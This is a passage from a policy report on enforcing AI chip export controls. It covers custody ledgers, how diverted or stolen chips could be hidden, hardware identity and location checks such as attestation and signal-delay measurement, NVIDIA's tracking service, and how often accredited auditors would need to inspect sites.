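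- the addresses at each end, with the dates of departure and arrival;
- the licence or exception that permits the transfer, and the declared end user and use;
- the carrier, and the number of any seal on the crate;
- copies of the invoice, the customs declaration and any lease for the site.

The sender and the receiver should both have to confirm each transfer. Under CNAS's rule, only the party that starts a transaction has to report it, so a single false report is enough to corrupt the record. If both had to confirm, the sender would report the shipment and the ledger would mark the chips as in transit. The sender would stay responsible for them until the receiver had counted them and signed.

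Suppose a server maker reports sending 120 chips and the warehouse finds 112. The entry stays open, with eight chips in dispute. If the server maker's report alone were enough to close the entry, the ledger would show 120 chips in the warehouse until the next stock count. Signing also needs a deadline, or two companies could leave missing chips "in transit" for months.

This works because buyers and sellers usually want different things. The seller wants payment for 120 chips, and the buyer doesn't want to pay for eight that never came. It fails when they collude, or when the buyer is willing to sign because it plans to divert the chips later.

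Company-1, the front company in the Super Micro case, would presumably have confirmed every delivery. But after sending servers to China, it would have had to either report an illegal transfer or claim to still hold them. An auditor could at least check the second claim by visiting and inspecting the stock.

### How a chip leaves the record

A chip should stay on the record until an independent witness has seen it destroyed. Until then, a failed die or module remains in its holder's stock under a separate heading, such as "rejected, awaiting destruction", and the holder is as responsible for it as for a working one.

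Chipmakers can also sell partly faulty dies as slower models, some of which may fall outside export controls. The ledger should record the reclassification and keep the die's identifier, in case someone has labelled a fast chip as a slow one.

When a technician removes a module from a server for repair, its recorded link to that server ends, and its move to the repair firm is recorded as an ordinary transfer. The replacement has its own custody record. The old module's record stays open under the repair firm's stock until the firm returns the module, sells it or has it destroyed. Otherwise, an owner could report a working module as faulty, collect a replacement and sell the original.

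A resale is also an ordinary transfer, except that the new owner may need to join the registry first. Somebody has to check who that owner is before the chips move.

At the end of a chip's life, the recycler should read its identifier before shredding it. A certificate giving only the weight of the scrap is weak evidence that the chip was destroyed, because other circuit boards could make up the same weight.

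Lost chips need a category of their own. If an owner can record a stolen chip as destroyed, nobody will look for it.

### Where an auditor has to be present

Documents are usually enough when two companies with opposing interests have separately recorded the same event. An auditor needs to be present when only one company can tell whether an entry is true, as with scrap.

| Stage | What documents or instruments can establish | What an auditor should see in person |
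|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and die testing | Wafers started, dies tested, materials bought | Occasional recounts of wafers and dies |
| Packaging | Dies received, memory used, packages shipped | Rejects, before and during destruction |
| Module testing | Result for each module, from the test machine | Failed modules, before and during destruction |
| Server assembly | Modules received, servers invoiced | A sample of finished servers, with the chips inside |
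| Transport | Both companies' confirmations, customs papers | Nothing, unless a seal is broken or the counts differ |
| Data centre | Delivery, lease and power contract | The installed servers, at first and then unannounced |
| Repair and resale | Faults reported, parts returned, new owner's identity | A sample of the repair firm's stock |
| Retirement | Recycler's certificate | Identifiers, then the destruction itself |

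Fabrication is the least obvious step to record, because only the foundry knows how many wafers it started. But many machines in a chip plant keep logs. Shavit suggests continuous video of key machines, as in the oversight of nuclear fuel production. Sastry and colleagues add that instruments on the production line, or unexplained purchases of materials, could reveal "ghost chips" that a plant had made without registering them. They think such underreporting is unlikely in practice.

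Existing stock is an exception to the division in the table. A company that declares 5,000 old chips may have no supplier records to match them against, so an auditor has to see the chips.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and no company has any stock at the start. A foundry sends 1,000 good dies to a packaging plant, which puts one die in each package and scraps 40 during packaging. A module maker mounts the other 960 on boards, and 20 of the modules fail their test. The remaining 940 go to a server maker, which builds 117 servers with eight chips each and keeps four modules as spares.

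| Holder | Received | Shipped | Scrapped | Left in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 0 |
| Module maker | 960 | 940 | 20 | 0 |
| Server maker | 940 | 936 | 0 | 4 |
| Data centre | 936 | 0 | 0 | 936 |

An auditor checks that the units received in each row equal the sum of the other three columns, and that each company's shipments match what the next company received. The auditor also checks that the 936 chips in the data centre, 4 spares, 40 scrapped packages and 20 scrapped modules add up to the original 1,000 dies.

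Now suppose a manager at the module maker steals 16 working modules, enough for two servers, and records them as test failures.

| | Ledger without the theft | Ledger after the theft and false report |
|---|---|---|
| Packages received by the module maker | 960 | 960 |
| Modules recorded as failed | 20 | 36 |
| Modules shipped to the server maker | 940 | 924 |
| Servers built | 117 | 115 |
| Spares | 4 | 4 |
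| Discrepancy in the ledger | 0 | 0 |

Every row still balances, since 924 plus 36 is 960. The double confirmation doesn't reveal the theft either, because the server maker truthfully confirms that it received 924 modules. Reconciliation detects theft only when the thief hasn't recorded a believable reason for the missing chips.

The failure rate has risen from 20 in 960 (2.1%) to 36 in 960 (3.8%), which could be a sign of theft. If modules fail independently and the true rate is 2.1%, the number of failures in a batch of 960 would have a standard deviation of about 4.4. The 16 extra failures are 3.6 standard deviations above the expected 20, which would rarely happen by chance. But real faults tend to cluster, for instance when a machine drifts out of adjustment, so a bad batch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft.

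The manager could avoid even that by taking one module from each of 16 batches. The total would then be 336 failures where the auditor expected 320. That excess is less than one standard deviation (about 17.7), so it would look like ordinary variation. And if he had been stealing since the factory opened, the auditor would only ever have seen the inflated failure rate.

Physical evidence is much stronger. The ledger lists 36 failed modules by identifier, so the reject cage should hold 36, but the auditor would find only 20. Even a spot check of five identifiers, chosen at random from the 36, would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing module. The manager could fill the gap with old boards, but the auditor would see that their identifiers were wrong if the auditor could read them in a way the manager couldn't fake. These checks work only if the auditor arrives before the failed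 modules are shredded.

Another source is the test machine's own log, which should contain a fault for each of the 36 but would instead show that 16 had passed or had never failed a test. An employee might also report the theft.

Finally, the stolen modules may reappear. If somebody asks for support on a module that the ledger lists as destroyed, or customs officers find it in a crate, the auditor can use its identifier to trace it to the batch and the manager's entry. If the ledger recorded only the number of failures, nobody could distinguish the module from others of its type or tell where it had left the chain.

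### Who should hold the ledger

A government registry is the simplest arrangement. BIS could check each transfer against the licences it has issued and start an investigation without asking anyone for the data. But foreign companies would be giving their purchasing records to the US government, and Convergence Analysis expects substantial resistance from American allies worried about surveillance.

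A single database would also attract spies. Sastry and colleagues see this danger in government reports on how companies use their computing power, and add that staff moving between the regulator and competing firms could carry secrets with them. Baker and colleagues consider ownership records less sensitive than usage records, which may contain the AI models themselves. They acknowledge that a hostile state could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

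A government database is safe from tampering only if the people who can edit it are reliable. BIS's patchy records of its own end-use checks aren't encouraging.

An independent repository, run by a company that neither makes nor buys chips, would hold the data. The European Union already requires a similar arrangement for tobacco. Each chip company could see only its own entries, so AMD could not see NVIDIA's customer list, while regulators and accredited auditors could see every entry. Foreign governments might also accept an independent repository more readily than a database inside BIS. But the repository's staff could alter or leak entries, so they would need auditing too.

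Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tracking chips across borders with a shared ledger, such as a blockchain, which gives several organisations a copy of the same record. Each block of entries includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the previous block. Changing an old entry changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block. To hide the change, someone would have to recompute every later block and replace everyone else's copies.

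The drawback is that competitors would hold copies of each other's sales records. Encrypting the entries would keep them confidential, but auditors would then need the keys to reconcile them.

An independent repository could combine the best features of these designs by keeping the full entries private and sending one fingerprint of the whole ledger to governments and companies every day. If an employee later changed an old entry, the ledger would no longer match the fingerprints that others had saved. This gives most of the protection of a blockchain without revealing companies' sales to their rivals, so it looks like the strongest option on these two criteria.

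The fingerprint would not reveal the theft of the 16 modules. It would show that nobody had altered the words "failed test, destroyed" since the manager entered them, but not whether the modules were ever shredded, because it is computed only from what people type in. Even Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call for a tamper-proof registry, would still send inspectors to compare its entries with factory logs and shipping papers.

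A tamper-resistant ledger does stop people from later changing what they recorded. If one of the 16 modules turned up in Shenzhen a year later, the manager could not reclassify it as lost in transit. The ledger would still contain his original entry, with his name and the date.

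## How can an auditor tell that the hardware on site is the hardware in the record?

An auditor can use a serial number to look up a ledger entry, but the number doesn't prove that the machine on site is the one recorded there. It may not even be a working machine, as with the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case. To rule out that kind of fraud, the auditor has to test the device itself. The better tests are more disruptive for the operator, because a server isn't earning money while an auditor has it opened or unplugged from the network.

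### Labels and seals

The simplest check is to scan the serial numbers on the racked hardware and compare them with the record. A match shows only that an object of roughly the right shape carries the right number. Reading the number through the server's management software is slightly better, since an empty case would not return one, but the operator controls that software and could make it report any number.

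Mismatches are more informative than matches. If the same serial number appears on two servers, at least one label is false, and if a serial number in the ledger appears nowhere on site, a server is missing. Shipping records also help when diverted hardware turns up elsewhere. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte recognised servers reportedly found in Shanghai as units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. That gives investigators a buyer to question, but only after the servers had reportedly reached China.

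A tamper-evident seal is a numbered tag or sticker that visibly breaks when someone opens the container it closes. An auditor could seal a crate at the factory or a server's case in the data centre, photograph the seal, and compare it with the photograph on the next visit. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the container since. It doesn't show what was inside when the auditor sealed it, so a seal is only worth applying after a stronger test of the hardware. A skilled attacker might copy the seal or get in through another panel, and technicians have to break seals to make legitimate repairs. Baker and colleagues want enclosures that resist tampering instead of just revealing it, but they say engineers still have to develop these.

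### Opening and running a sample

Opening a server shows whether it contains eight accelerator modules or scrap metal. The auditor has to take the machine out of service first, so on a large site this is practical only for a sample. The auditor should draw the sample from the ledger after arriving. If the operator knows in advance which servers will be opened, it can put genuine ones in those positions. If the auditor chooses from the machines present instead of the ledger, a missing server can't be selected.

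The right sample size depends on how many replicas the auditor wants to be able to find. If a site has *N* servers, *d* of them are replicas, and the auditor opens *n* at random, the chance of missing every replica is:

C(*N* − *d*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a site with 500 servers, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Replicas among 500 servers | Servers to open for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
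|---|---|
| 50 | 28 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 1 | 475 |

Opening a small random sample of servers is enough to catch large-scale substitution. If replicas had replaced the 74 diverted servers in the Taiwanese case, opening four of the 130 servers in the order would have had a 97% chance of exposing at least one replica. But if only a handful were replicas, the auditor would have to open nearly half the servers on site for a similar chance of finding one, which operators would not welcome.

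Looking inside also has limits because heat sinks cover the chips. A careful forger could install dead boards or boards from an older, unrestricted model.

An auditor can detect dead boards by switching the machine on and running a calculation whose answer and running time on the declared chip model are known. The calculation should fill most of the chip's memory, and it should start from numbers the auditor picks on the spot so that the operator can't prepare the answer. A correct result on time proves that hardware of roughly the declared computing power did the work. A meter on the server's power supply provides a second check, because a machine draws much more electricity when calculating hard than when idle.

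The result of a test job doesn't identify the chip. It also doesn't prove that the chip is in the room, because a replica with a network connection could pass the job to a real server elsewhere. So the auditor needs to disconnect the machine from outside networks first. All the machines in the sample should run the job at once, because otherwise one genuine server could do the work for each of them in turn. The test requires a login, power, cooling and about an hour when no customer is using the servers.

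### Asking the chip to prove its identity

Attestation can identify a particular chip. It relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside the chip and can sign messages, while anyone who has the public key can check the signatures. A check on site would go as follows:

1. At manufacture, the chipmaker places a private key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate ties the key to that one unit.
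2. On site, the auditor generates a long random number.
3. The server passes the number to the chip. The chip adds measurements of its own firmware and signs the whole message with its private key.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the public key, then checks that the certificate leads back to the chipmaker's master key, known as its root of trust.
5. The auditor compares the firmware measurements with the chipmaker's reference values, to see whether somebody has altered the firmware.
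6. The auditor looks up the chip's identity in the custody ledger.

The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise, an operator could record one good answer, sell the chip, and replay the recording to every later inspector.

A valid signature proves that something holding that chip's private key has just answered. An inert replica can't produce that signature, and neither can a genuine chip with another chip's label. The test is quick enough to run on every server on site without opening any of them, so auditors don't have to rely on a sample.

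But the answer may have come from a chip somewhere else. The undated design proposal *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains that most AI chips can't run the whole exchange themselves. The server's ordinary processor relays the signed messages, so a replica in Malaysia could forward the auditor's number to the real chip in Shanghai and return a valid signature. Again, the auditor can prevent this by cutting off the server's outside communication during the test.

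The other weakness is that the key must stay secret. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial security features of this kind are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls robust protection against tampering essential. A smuggler can work on the chip for as long as he likes, and if he extracted the key, he could put it in a cheap device that answers in the chip's place. Each chip has its own key, so he would have to repeat the work for each one. That might be too expensive for a thousand chips, unless a design flaw made extraction easy.

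### Relying on the chipmaker's keys

An auditor who relies on a manufacturer's attestation service still has to trust the manufacturer, which outside auditing is supposed to avoid. In NVIDIA's system, the certificates on each chip depend on NVIDIA's root of trust. NVIDIA also runs the online service that compares the chip's measurements with reference values NVIDIA generated and returns a pass or a fail.

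How much this matters depends on whom the auditor suspects. NVIDIA has no obvious reason to certify replicas of its own products. More plausibly, a smuggler might bribe someone with access to the certificate system, or the company might be slow to follow up a failed check at a very large customer. For export controls, relying on NVIDIA is a weakness but not a fatal one. It would be much more serious under a treaty between rival states. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification that relies on chips' built-in features.

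Several changes could reduce the dependence, but for AI chips they all remain proposals. The simplest is for the auditor to keep a copy of the certificate list. The chipmaker would hand over each batch of certificates as it issued them, and the auditor would compare their number with the number of good chips in the ledger. If 960 packages left the plant and the chipmaker issued 980 certificates, someone would have to explain the other 20. The auditor would also notice a certificate that first appeared months later for a chip nobody had recorded. The auditor could then check signatures against its own list, without asking NVIDIA's service. This requires no change to the chips, but the auditor still couldn't detect a certificate that was false from the start.

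Witnessed enrolment would go further by letting the auditor later recognise a chip without any certificate from the manufacturer. The auditor would place its own equipment on the test line at the packaging plant. When a chip first powered up, it would generate its own pair of keys, and the equipment would record the public key next to the identifier of the die inside.

Even then, the auditor would have to trust the chip's design. A chip could generate its keys predictably, or leak them to someone who knew how to request them. To rule this out, someone would have to scan the finished circuits and confirm that they match a published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

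A physical fingerprint identifies a chip without a stored key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and software can measure some of them. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed this for ordinary graphics processors, in a study of how websites could track their visitors. A graphics processor contains many small execution units that work in parallel. The researchers' program gave one unit a slow task while the others finished immediately, so the total time depended on that unit's speed. Repeating this across the units produced a pattern of speeds that could distinguish nominally identical devices.

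*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) applies fingerprinting to export enforcement. Someone would measure every chip before sale and store the results as its fingerprint. Later, a trusted server would send the chip a new challenge and compare its response with that fingerprint. If an independent auditor took the first measurements, nobody would need to trust a secret created by the manufacturer.

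Tee and Happel correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips by their fingerprints, but only in small-scale tests. A registry would hold millions of chips, and a small test can't show how often two of them would have fingerprints too similar to tell apart. The fingerprints would also have to remain recognizable after years of heat, wear and software updates. For now, fingerprinting looks more promising as a second check on a suspicious chip than as a replacement for keys.

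### Measuring distance by signal delay

None of these tests would have caught the smuggler in the Malaysian case, because the chips were genuine and would all have passed on the day of the visit. An auditor also needs a way to detect whether chips are moved after the visit.

Satellite positioning is an obvious candidate, but it works badly inside data centres and is easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper with the same title as the design proposal, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking a GPS signal at about $200. It favours measuring delay instead. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal can beat the speed of light, so a quick reply means that the chip must be nearby:

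maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most about 100 kilometres. In an example from IAPS, the round trip between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 9.33 milliseconds. The chip is therefore at most 933 kilometres from Osaka, and no part of China is that close. If a buyer moved the chip to Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48.48 milliseconds and the limit would grow to 4,848 kilometres. A circle of that radius around Osaka contains most of China, but also Japan, Korea and the Philippines.

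A short delay therefore proves that a chip is near, but a long delay may only mean that internet traffic took a detour. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip with a delay of 356 milliseconds could be up to 35,600 kilometres away, which is more than the distance between any two points on Earth. An honest owner with a poor connection may thus fail the test, so a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

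The distance limit also depends on the signal speed the auditor assumes. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at roughly 300 kilometres per millisecond, about 50% faster than fibre. A smuggler with such a link could have a chip reply in time from beyond the limit calculated for fibre. If the auditor uses the higher speed to be safe, the Tokyo chip's limit grows from 933 to about 1,400 kilometres, far enough to include Shanghai, and the test no longer clears the chip. IAPS suggests that this cautious version might fail to clear chips that really are close by in more than half of cases. More landmarks would help, because a landmark in Tokyo would get a much faster reply.

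*Location Verification for AI Chips*, the later design proposal, describes how to reduce errors. Each landmark sends about 20 signals and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a signal down. Landmarks regularly time signals between one another to learn how delay relates to distance in their region. The system then combines several landmarks' results and flags a chip only if it looks suspicious over hours or days. The proposal cites research that used 80 landmarks to locate computers in Europe to within about 100 kilometres.

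Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse across town or detect an unlicensed sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same building.

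IAPS cites experiments in which attackers selectively added delays and shifted a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping notice. This works against an auditor who is trying to pinpoint a chip, but it doesn't help a smuggler who needs to show that a chip in Shanghai is within 933 kilometres of Osaka, because added delay can only make the chip look further away. The smuggler would do better to take over a landmark and falsify its timings, or to extract the chip's key and put it in a small device in Osaka. Delay measures the distance to whatever holds the key, so the method's security depends on the key staying in the chip.

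CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

### Chips in boxes

A chip can't answer a signal without power and a network connection, so delay measurement doesn't work while the chip is in a crate, a customs shed or a warehouse, where much of the alleged diversion happened. Flying Tiger allegedly exported its first servers so soon after delivery that they may never have run in Taiwan.

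When a chip doesn't respond, it is hard to tell from that alone whether it is waiting for a rack, broken, or running in China behind a firewall that blocks the landmarks. A custody record helps by establishing when the chip should respond. If the ledger shows that 80 servers left the factory on 3 March and that the buyer must install them by the end of the month, the auditor can start asking on 1 April about any that have not responded to a landmark. *Location Verification for AI Chips* similarly proposes requiring owners to report resales and retirements, so that a chip doesn't stop responding without explanation.

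A battery-powered tracker can show where a crate is in transit. US authorities have secretly put trackers in some chip shipments they were already investigating, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. An auditor could use trackers openly, but a smuggler who knew about one could leave it in the warehouse with the packaging. The auditor would also need to seal the crate and test the servers on arrival.

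### Visits, video and delay compared

Avellar compares three chip location checks that BIS or an auditor could put in place within about a year: on-site inspection, video and delay measurement. For video, the auditor would direct the walkthrough live, for example by telling a technician to go to rack 14, pull out the third server and hold its label up to the camera. This makes it harder to film the same server twice or to use an old recording. But the operator can still stage the scene, and Avellar warns that AI can now create synthetic video feeds.

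An auditor could strengthen the video check by asking for a signature on a fresh random number while the camera is running, because synthetic footage can't supply one. But the video wouldn't prove that the signature came from the server on the screen, so the auditor would learn little more than from attestation alone.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
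| On-site visit | That servers are real and present, and with attestation that they are the recorded ones | Costly, and true only for that day | High-risk exports and suspicious results from other checks |
| Auditor-directed video | That something resembling the server is in front of a camera | Staged scenes and synthetic footage | Minor queries, such as a server offline for repair |
| Delay measurement | That whatever holds a chip's key is within a certain distance | Blind to chips without power; can't identify the building or the owner | Frequent checks between visits |

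Avellar suggests layering the methods, using delay measurement first to detect problems and then video or a visit when something looks wrong. CSET is more critical of video. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the CSET researchers, reports that the researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurement met all four criteria. Video and inspections in which the owner posts hardware to the inspector did not meet the security criterion.

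The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurement. This result strongly supports using delay measurement for routine checks, but visits are still needed to find out why a chip has stopped responding. CSET wants inspections to supplement the system, and says that the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention.

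### What is in use by late 2026

NVIDIA has the only large deployment, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring data-centre hardware with customer-installed software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported at the time that the service could also indicate a chip's approximate location from its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and checks the integrity of each supported chip daily or on demand.

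NVIDIA has since made the tool less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the aim is to verify chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, and that NVIDIA will check customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date.

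A year earlier, the industry was still disputing whether tracking was possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking.

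Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly imported more than that by itself. Attestation works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the service can list an older H100 or H200 but can't verify it cryptographically. NVIDIA's technical introduction explains attestation in detail but doesn't describe any measurement of distance. The service groups machines by the site under which the customer enrolled them.

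No independent auditor has a role in the system. NVIDIA supplies the keys, the reference values and the service that compares them, and the customer decides where to install the software. The software is open source, so an auditor could inspect what it collects. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data, and Korea JoongAng Daily cites a TechCrunch report that the tool can't identify smuggled chips by itself. If a cloud company took delivery of 1,000 GPUs and enrolled 900, it could get a clean report on all 900, and only someone with the delivery records could discover that the other 100 were left out.

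## How would accredited auditors work, and how many inspections would they need?

Delivery records reveal missing chips only if someone has a duty to compare the records with the chips in the racks. Grunewald and Onni Aarne, both of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose giving that duty to a private firm accredited by BIS. They estimate that about 70 inspections a month could cover a million chips, at a cost of about 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. The estimate is plausible if the chips are in a few hundred large data centres, but much too low if they are spread over thousands of small sites, where a smuggler would probably prefer to put them.

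### Accreditation and the audit plan

BIS would have to approve an auditing firm and its audit plan before importers could hire the firm. The plan would presumably set out how often the firm visits, how it picks sites and what it checks there. The firm would be responsible for detecting diversion and reporting it to BIS, but would have no power to seize chips or fine anyone.

BIS would not have to decide in advance what kind of firm is best at auditing chips. Accountants are used to reconciling records, but few have opened a server. Inspection companies have staff near ports and factories in many countries. A start-up might find a cheaper method than site visits, and Grunewald and Aarne want auditors to be free to use one if BIS accepts it. They expect the firms to compete on price while meeting BIS's standards, but it is unclear whether importers would prefer thorough auditors or lenient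 ones.

BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, puts the maximum civil penalty for an export violation at about $374,000, though the law allows twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If BIS applied the flat figure to auditors, the fine would equal the fees from about 125 inspections at the price the proposal implies. That could close a start-up but would have little effect on a large accounting firm. Losing accreditation would be a heavier punishment for either, because importers could no longer hire the firm for this work.

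An auditor that followed a weak plan would be in compliance even if it missed a thousand stolen chips. So BIS's review of the plans matters at least as much as its power to punish. The reviewers would need to know some statistics, since a plan can require hundreds of visits and still leave most sites unvisited.

Grunewald and Aarne estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time staff at BIS could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. They point out that BIS has run a similar programme for validated end-users. BIS (2025) describes these as named organisations abroad that can receive certain goods under a general authorisation instead of a licence for each export. BIS vets them, reads their periodic reports, arranges site visits and can revoke the authorisation.

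The data-centre version of the validated end-user programme would have been the natural starting point. Its members had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, as Avellar explains. But BIS abolished it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS still has experience with other validated end-users, but the rules on data-centre inventories would have to come from elsewhere.

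### Attaching the duty to an export

If BIS attaches the duty to a licence, officials examine the buyer's application before the chips leave. A licence exception requires no application. Buyers would like the exception for its speed and might accept inspections in return. But a front company would also get its chips sooner, and the chips might be gone before the auditor's first visit.

The licence therefore looks safer for places with a record of diversion. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Before the rule, many sales to Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence, so BIS had nothing to attach an audit condition to.

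Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new requirement in those five countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption requires monthly reporting. If BIS wanted auditors in those companies' data centres too, it could make an audit a further condition of the exemption.

The exception route is also still open. The November rule removed several licence exceptions for AI chips, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it kept one for the manufacture of advanced computing hardware. There is also a precedent for making an export depend on a private inspector. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened certain chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review and required independent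 third-party testing. However, those testers examine a product before it ships and do not check who holds it a year later.

### A visit from start to finish

In a paper they co-wrote, Avellar and Grunewald describe the inspection. Beforehand, the company sends the auditor its licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the inspectors' escorts. At the site, the inspectors check the escorts' credentials, compare a random sample of chips with the list, test that machines work and look for signs of tampering on the labels. They photograph what they find, with the time and location embedded in each picture. Their report then goes to BIS, which can use it when the licence comes up for renewal.

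Avellar recounts an allegation from the Super Micro indictment that shows why credentials need checking. During an inspection, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. An inspector with a list of names could at least have asked why this person was not on it.

If auditors request documents a week before a visit, a dishonest operator will know they are coming. Auditors could avoid this by requiring every site to update its file each month, so they already have the documents when they arrive unannounced.

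The other problem is that the company under inspection supplies the list of serial numbers. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes the general point that end-use certificates are self-reported, and that nobody planning a diversion will admit it in one. So the auditor needs the seller's delivery records or, better, a chip registry. BIS's existing records are a poor substitute because, as Avellar notes, they add up shipments over time and don't show what a site holds today.

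### The arithmetic behind 70 visits a month

Grunewald and Aarne estimate that if auditors visited larger sites more often, 70 inspections a month per million chips would give them a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a random chip had been diverted. The accuracy of this estimate depends mainly on how many sites hold the million chips.

Suppose there are *k* sites of equal size, and the auditor picks one at random for each visit, ignoring where it has been before. The chance that a single visit misses a particular site is 1 − 1/*k*. For *n* independent visits, the chance that at least one of them reaches the site is:

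1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*

Six months at 70 visits a month gives *n* = 420. The formula then reaches 95% when *k* is about 140, which would mean roughly 7,100 chips at each site. With 140 sites, the auditor visits each one three times on average, but by chance never visits about one in 20.

If the auditor never visits the same site twice in the six months, the chance of reaching a given site is *n*/*k*. The same 420 visits then reach 95% of about 442 sites, with some 2,300 chips each. This is more efficient, but an operator who has just been inspected knows that the inspectors won't return before the period ends. An auditor could compromise by visiting most sites once and keeping some visits for surprise returns.

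The table applies the first formula to different numbers of sites, using the proposal's implied price of about $3,000 a visit.

| Sites sharing a million chips | Chips per site | Chance that 420 visits reach a given site | Visits a month for a 95% chance | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 25 | $0.9 million |
| 140 | 7,100 | 95% | 70 | $2.5 million |
| 442 | 2,300 | 61% | 221 | $7.9 million |
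| 1,333 | 750 | 27% | 665 | $24 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4% | About 5,000 | $180 million |

According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the November rule's threshold for a "significant" amount of remote computing works out at about 750 H100s. If a million chips were spread across data centres of that size, 70 visits a month would leave nearly three-quarters of the sites unvisited after six months.

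Six months is also long enough for a shell company to disappear before an auditor arrives. With 140 sites, the chance that an auditor reaches a given site within one month of a diversion is only 39%. Inspections on this schedule would still deter a company that expected to stay in business.

### Where a smuggler would go

Visiting larger sites more often raises the chance of reaching the site where a randomly chosen chip is installed. Suppose that 50 large sites hold 16,000 chips each and 1,000 small sites hold 200 each, for a total of one million. If the auditor gave all 1,050 sites an equal chance of selection for each visit, 420 visits would have a 33% chance of reaching that chip's site. If the auditor instead selected sites in proportion to the number of chips they hold, the chance would rise to about 82%.

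That average combines large sites, which the auditor would almost certainly visit, with small sites, which would each have an 8% chance of a visit. Smugglers can choose to buy through small companies, and they would quickly learn that auditors rarely visit them.

If the auditor moved 300 of its 420 visits to the small sites, each small site's chance of a visit would rise to 26%, and each large site would still have a 91% chance. The average chance across all chips would fall slightly, to about 78%. So an auditor could make the scheme better at catching smugglers but score worse on the proposal's measure. BIS should ask every applicant for the chance of a visit at its least-visited sites, as well as the average. It could also tell auditors to concentrate on new companies, resellers and buyers whose orders don't fit their business.

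### An inspector who can be fooled

These figures hold only if an inspector who reaches the right site always detects the diversion. If inspectors recognise a substitute only half the time, each random visit has a 1 in 280 chance of exposing a diversion at one of the 140 sites, and 420 visits have a combined chance of about 78% instead of 95%. To get back to 95%, the auditor would need to make about 140 visits a month.

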